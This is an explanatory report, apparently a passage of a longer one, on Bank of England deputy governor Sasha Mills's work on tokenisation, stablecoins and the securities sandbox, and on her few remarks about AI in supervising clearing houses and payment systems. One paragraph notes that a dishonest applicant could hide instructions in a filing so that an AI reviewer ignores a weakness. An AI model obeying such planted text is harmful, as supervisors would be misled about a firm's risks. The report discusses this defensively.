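Mills said the Bank aimed to finalise its stablecoin regime by the end of the year. It settled the main policy in June and took comments on the detailed rules until 22 September. It planned to complete the rules by the end of December (Bank of England, 2026). Some supporting material will follow in 2027.

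Mills promised further policy on how tokens used as collateral could meet the existing requirements for central counterparties (CCPs). A CCP that accepts a government bond as margin could in principle accept a tokenised version of the same bond, but it would need to be sure that it could enforce its claim to the token in court and that the ledger would keep working in a crisis. The Bank of England (2026) kept the promise on 29 October, when it published a draft rulebook and opened a consultation on CCPs accepting tokenised forms of assets that are already eligible. The rules are not yet final.

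The sandbox has made less progress. Mills wanted firms to be able to settle trades there in regulated stablecoins, but tests of this are now due in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *UK Launches Project Athena, Seeks Digital Securities Sandbox Extension to 2032* (2026). The government plans its first pilot issue of a digital gilt, a tokenised government bond, for the same year. Mills had presented the gilt as a way to encourage firms to build DLT systems in the UK.

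On 7 December the authorities published a plan with 18 initiatives. *FCA and Bank of England commit to 18 steps for tokenised markets* (Wraight, 2026) reported that the Bank and the FCA were working with 18 firms in the sandbox, up from 16 in May, and aimed to have permanent rules by mid-2028. Applications are expected to close around March 2027. The government wants to extend the sandbox by three years, to January 2032, which would give firms more time if the permanent rules are late.

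Mills had addressed demand on 1 October in a speech called "New horizons". According to a summary by the conference organiser Proof of Talk, she committed the Bank to focusing on outcomes, supporting testing and growth, making its processes clearer, bringing the industry together and working with authorities overseas. She also said that commercial users would decide which technologies and business models succeeded. Andrew Bailey also addressed demand on 7 December, saying that firms would have to use tokenised assets in real transactions for the technology to improve UK markets, according to EconoTimes' *Bailey calls for wider use of tokenised assets in UK markets* (2026).

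## How AI entered Mills's public statements, 2024 to 2026

Mills has said little about artificial intelligence (AI) in public. Her known remarks are four sentences in two speeches from 2025 and a few bullet points in an interview from January 2026. They concern the use of AI in running and supervising financial market infrastructure (FMI). She did not mention AI in five of her other speeches between May 2024 and January 2026. Her colleagues at the Bank of England have said much more about it, especially since April 2026, and have paid more attention to its dangers.

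### The Eurofi panel of September 2024

AI first appears in connection with Mills in a panel title. According to the Bank of England's diary of her engagements, she spoke on 11 September 2024 at a conference run by Eurofi, a European forum for the financial industry and its regulators. The session was on the digital transformation of securities markets, and its title listed "AI use cases" after blockchain, tokenisation and smart contracts.

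According to Eurofi's summary of the discussion, *Digital transformation of securities markets* (2024), the chair said that these technologies could make markets more efficient but also carried risks. The summary identifies speakers only by role, such as "a Central Bank official", so none of its remarks can safely be attributed to Mills. Eurofi listed a different Bank of England speaker, Nathanaël Benjamin, for another session that day, which had an AI policy officer from the Dutch central bank on its panel.

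Some of Mills's colleagues were already speaking about AI. Randall Kroszner, an external member of both the Financial Policy Committee and the Financial Market Infrastructure Committee, gave a speech on it at City Week on 21 May 2024. In *Balancing the productivity opportunities of financial technology and AI*, Kroszner (2024) described both committees as alert to AI's opportunities and risks. Speaking at the same conference that day, Mills (2024) argued in *The UK's Digital Securities Sandbox* that regulators should engage with wholly new technology while firms are still developing it, but she was talking about distributed ledgers.

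Her speeches that autumn dealt with a different kind of automation, such as smart contracts, which follow rules someone wrote in advance. A machine-learning model instead derives its rules from past data, and its operator may not know how it will respond to an unusual day.

### Monitoring markets and testing clearing houses

Mills's earliest known remarks on AI come from a speech on 10 February 2025, in which she set out her priorities for the year to the chairs, chief executives and independent directors of the UK's FMIs. The speech was about 2,000 words long, with one sentence on AI and another on machine learning. She said new technology could help make FMIs more resilient if introduced safely, and gave the example of AI's "huge potential" for monitoring market activity and risk.

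Mills's three priorities were operational resilience, safe innovation and financial resilience. AI was not one of them, but *BoE's Mills outlines regulation priorities for FMIs*, in the trade publication Finadium, mentioned AI first, which makes her remark look more important than it was.

A clearing house could use a monitoring system to watch its members, though Mills did not describe one. A simple system raises an alert when one figure crosses a fixed threshold, for example when a member's position grows by half in a day. But a member might pay its margin calls a little later each day while its share price slips and its positions come to resemble those of another weak member. None of these changes alone would trigger an alert, but a model that has learned what normal behaviour looks like could flag the combination.

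The drawback is false alarms, because members rarely get into serious trouble. A clearing house that scores 100 members on 250 trading days makes 25,000 assessments a year. If five of these concern a member in real difficulty, and the model catches four but wrongly flags 1% of the rest, staff receive about 254 alerts, only four of them correct, and may stop taking them seriously.

The second remark was about the Bank's own work. Mills said that more computing power and techniques like machine learning might let supervisors assess firms from their desks more often and more widely, for example through more regular stress tests against a wider range of scenarios.

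In a basic stress test of a central counterparty (CCP), analysts apply a set of price moves to the members' positions and calculate the CCP's loss if, say, its two largest members fail. They compare that loss with the margin and other resources the CCP holds. The choice of scenarios matters because a member's positions usually offset each other. A member might lose £100 million on one position and gain £90 million on another, a net loss of £10 million. If the second market doesn't move as usual, the loss is £100 million, and a short list of historical scenarios may not include such a day.

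Machine learning can widen the list by replacing most of the slow calculations with estimates. If one full calculation takes ten minutes, a computer can work through about 1,000 scenarios in a week. Analysts can then train a model on the results to predict the loss from the price moves. The model might estimate the losses in 100,000 scenarios within minutes, and analysts would run the full calculation on the 50 that look worst, which would take about eight hours.

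This method works best for scenarios that resemble the original 1,000. The model could badly underestimate the loss in a kind of crisis that those 1,000 did not include, and that scenario would then not reach the final 50. Analysts can reduce this risk by also running the full calculation on a random sample of the scenarios that the model rated as mild.

### Sandbox filings that software can read

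Mills again mentioned AI briefly in Amsterdam on 8 October 2025, in a speech of about 3,000 words on new market structures. She said in one sentence that AI, machine learning and other data-driven innovations could improve how FMIs run their operations and build resilience. She then said that robust risk management must accompany new technologies, but her examples of risk were about distributed ledgers.

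Her other remark is her most concrete on AI because it describes something the Bank was already doing. The Bank asks firms in the Digital Securities Sandbox, and applicants, to submit all regulatory materials in machine-readable form so that it can use AI in its reviews. She presented this as part of "tech to check", the use of technology to make supervision more efficient. She did not name the AI tools or explain how much supervisors rely on them.

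A scanned contract is an image, so software has to convert it to text first and may get some words wrong. A machine-readable file already contains the text, and the firm may also have labelled the important figures. Suppose an applicant states in its business plan that it can restore its service within two hours. Its recovery plan, 200 pages later, allows six hours for rebuilding records, and a supplier has agreed by contract to help within eight. A supervisor reading the documents on different days might miss the contradiction. Software could show the three figures together, with links to the passages, and the supervisor could ask the firm which one is right.

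The Bank could also search all the filings at once to find out, for instance, how many firms in the sandbox depend on the same cloud provider, which no firm could tell from its own documents.

A language model reviewing a document can overlook a clause or report one that does not exist. Firms may learn which phrases produce a favourable summary, and a dishonest applicant could hide instructions in a file to make the model ignore a weakness. Supervisors can guard against these problems by checking the original passages before they decide, although this takes up some of the time that AI review saves.

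In a short news report for MNI, *BOE To Encourage Responsible Innovation*, Moore highlighted the point that new technologies, including AI, would help the Bank achieve its regulatory aims more efficiently.

### A ten-year outlook for clearing

Mills named her widest range of uses for AI in an interview with the European Association of CCP Clearing Houses (EACH), which Mondo Visione published on 15 January 2026. Asked how she saw clearing in ten years' time, she gave an answer in note form that included better risk models "through technology and AI" and AI-driven tests of firms' operational resilience. She added that regulators would need to use new technologies in their own supervision and make sure they fully understood those in the market. These are predictions in a career profile and do not commit the Bank to any policy.

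One of a CCP's risk models sets initial margin. It typically uses past price moves to find a level of margin that losses should exceed on only one day in a hundred. An AI model could also use trading volumes, option prices and other signs of stress. If it detected rising risk early, the CCP could raise margin in small steps and spare its members a sudden margin call.

However, there is little data on extreme days. Ten years of trading gives about 2,500 days, and the worst 1% is only 25 of them. A model with hundreds of inputs can easily find coincidental patterns in those 25 days. It would fit the past very well but could still set margin too low in the next crisis.

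It also takes a long time to find out whether such a model works. Losses should exceed margin on two or three days out of 250 trading days. Even a sound model would have five or more such days in about one year in nine, so a bad year does not prove that the model is faulty. If the CCP retrains the model every month, most of the year's results come from versions it no longer uses.

Members would also find it harder to prepare, because a margin simulator might produce a different estimate each time the CCP retrained the model. A fund that set aside cash based on last week's estimate could still face an unexpected margin call. A CCP could limit the damage by capping how much the AI model can change margin in a day, or by using it only to advise staff who run a simpler model.

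AI-driven resilience testing would check more of the ways a system can fail. A payment system with 40 important components has 40 possible single failures, 780 possible pairs and 9,880 possible groups of three. Staff can rehearse only a few of these, but software could try many more on a copy of the system and look for combinations that keep the service down for longer than its impact tolerance.

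A simulated copy does not include tired staff, a supplier who fails to answer the phone or a bank that refuses to reconnect. In 2024, Mills had asked for more realistic tests involving banks and suppliers. Simulations could not replace those tests, but they could help choose the scenarios.

Two weeks after the interview appeared, Mills set out the Bank's innovation priorities for 2026 without mentioning AI. No later remark by her on AI is known. The Bank of England's *Speeches*, a list running from mid-April to 1 December 2026, includes only one speech by Mills, "New horizons", given on 1 October. It was about digital assets, and Proof of Talk's summary of it does not mention AI.

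### The Bank's warnings about AI in 2026

By then AI had become a prominent subject at the Bank. The House of Commons Treasury Committee had accused the Bank of taking a "wait and see" approach to AI in finance. In a letter of 1 April, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026) rejected that description but agreed that AI had broad and probably long-term implications for the financial system.

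Later that month, Breeden said the Bank was testing how AI might cause "herding", according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). Herding means that many traders act the same way at once. Suppose ten funds use similar AI models, and each fund's model signals it to sell £200 million of shares when share prices fall 2%. Together the funds sell £2 billion into a falling market. If their models differed, some funds might buy instead. When traders herd, margin rises for many members of a clearing house at once, and the clearing house could struggle to find buyers for a failed member's positions.

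Cyber risk drew more attention the same month, when Anthropic, a US AI company, launched Mythos, a model that is good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Governor Andrew Bailey said Anthropic might have "found a way to crack the whole cyber risk world open". In May the Bank signed a joint statement on cyber resilience and frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time).

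When such a model finds a flaw, the operator of a payment system has to decide how long to test a software update before installing it. The operator might normally test for two weeks, because a faulty update can stop payments. But if attackers can exploit the flaw within two days, both waiting and installing the update without proper testing are dangerous.

Insurance Journal also reported the Treasury Committee's complaint that the finance ministry had not committed to bringing major AI and cloud companies under the critical third parties regime before the end of 2026. The July designations partly addressed this complaint, as they included large cloud providers but no specialist AI company such as Anthropic.

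In *Agents of change*, a speech at the European Central Bank's forum in Sintra at the end of June, Breeden (2026) told central bankers that they had to keep the next technology surprise from becoming "a test of financial stability". She also said that AI was likely to be a key source of long-term economic growth, and that the Bank of England had promoted the responsible use of AI for some years.

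An AI agent takes actions for its user, such as placing an order or making a payment. People react to a better savings rate over days or weeks, and many never react. But if a million customers of one bank let agents look for the best rate, and each agent moves £2,000 on the same afternoon, £2 billion leaves the bank. The payment system has to process the rush of transfers, and the bank has to find the money to settle them.

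As chair of the Financial Stability Board, Bailey warned G20 finance ministers and central bank governors in a letter that advanced AI posed risks to financial infrastructure, according to SiliconANGLE's *Bank of England governor warns of AI-related financial system risks* (2026). He also listed the high prices of AI-related assets among the weaknesses that could lead to a market correction.

On 30 September, the day before Mills gave "New horizons", Popowicz (2026) reported in *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* that Bailey wanted a way to shut AI systems down. The Financial Policy Committee said AI was increasing the risks to financial stability and making them more intertwined.

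A kill switch is easier to use on a system that others can do without, such as one fund's trading program, than on a system inside an FMI. If a payment operator switches off the AI that screens transfers for fraud, it must let payments through unchecked or stop them, unless it has kept a simpler screening method ready. The operator would need to test that fallback in advance, as it tests its plans for other disruptions to critical services.

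### Why the emphasis differs

Mills's known remarks are mostly about what AI can do for FMIs and their supervisors, while Bailey and Breeden have spent more time on how it could harm the financial system. But Breeden also expects large economic benefits from AI, and Mills made its safe introduction a condition. Mills also thanked Breeden for contributing to both of her 2025 speeches that mention AI.

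The division of responsibilities at the Bank probably explains much of the difference. Breeden is the deputy governor for financial stability. Benjamin, as executive director for financial stability strategy and risk, represented the Bank on the panel described in Eurofi's *How will AI transform financial services in the short to medium term*. Mills is responsible for a particular group of firms, and most of her speeches are about changes to the rules those firms must follow.

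Timing also matters, because all of Mills's known remarks came before the launch of Mythos, but it can't be the whole explanation, since Kroszner was already discussing the risks of AI in May 2024. Mills's audiences may also have influenced what she emphasised. She spoke to FMI leaders, a financial markets conference and a clearing association, often about innovation, whereas Breeden's letter answered criticism from Parliament and Bailey's went to finance ministers.

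None of Mills's known remarks concern AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems act as their designers and users intend) or the possibility that AI could cause a catastrophe for humanity, so they don't show what she thinks about either. The 2026 Mills Review of AI in retail finance is the work of Sheldon Mills, a different person.
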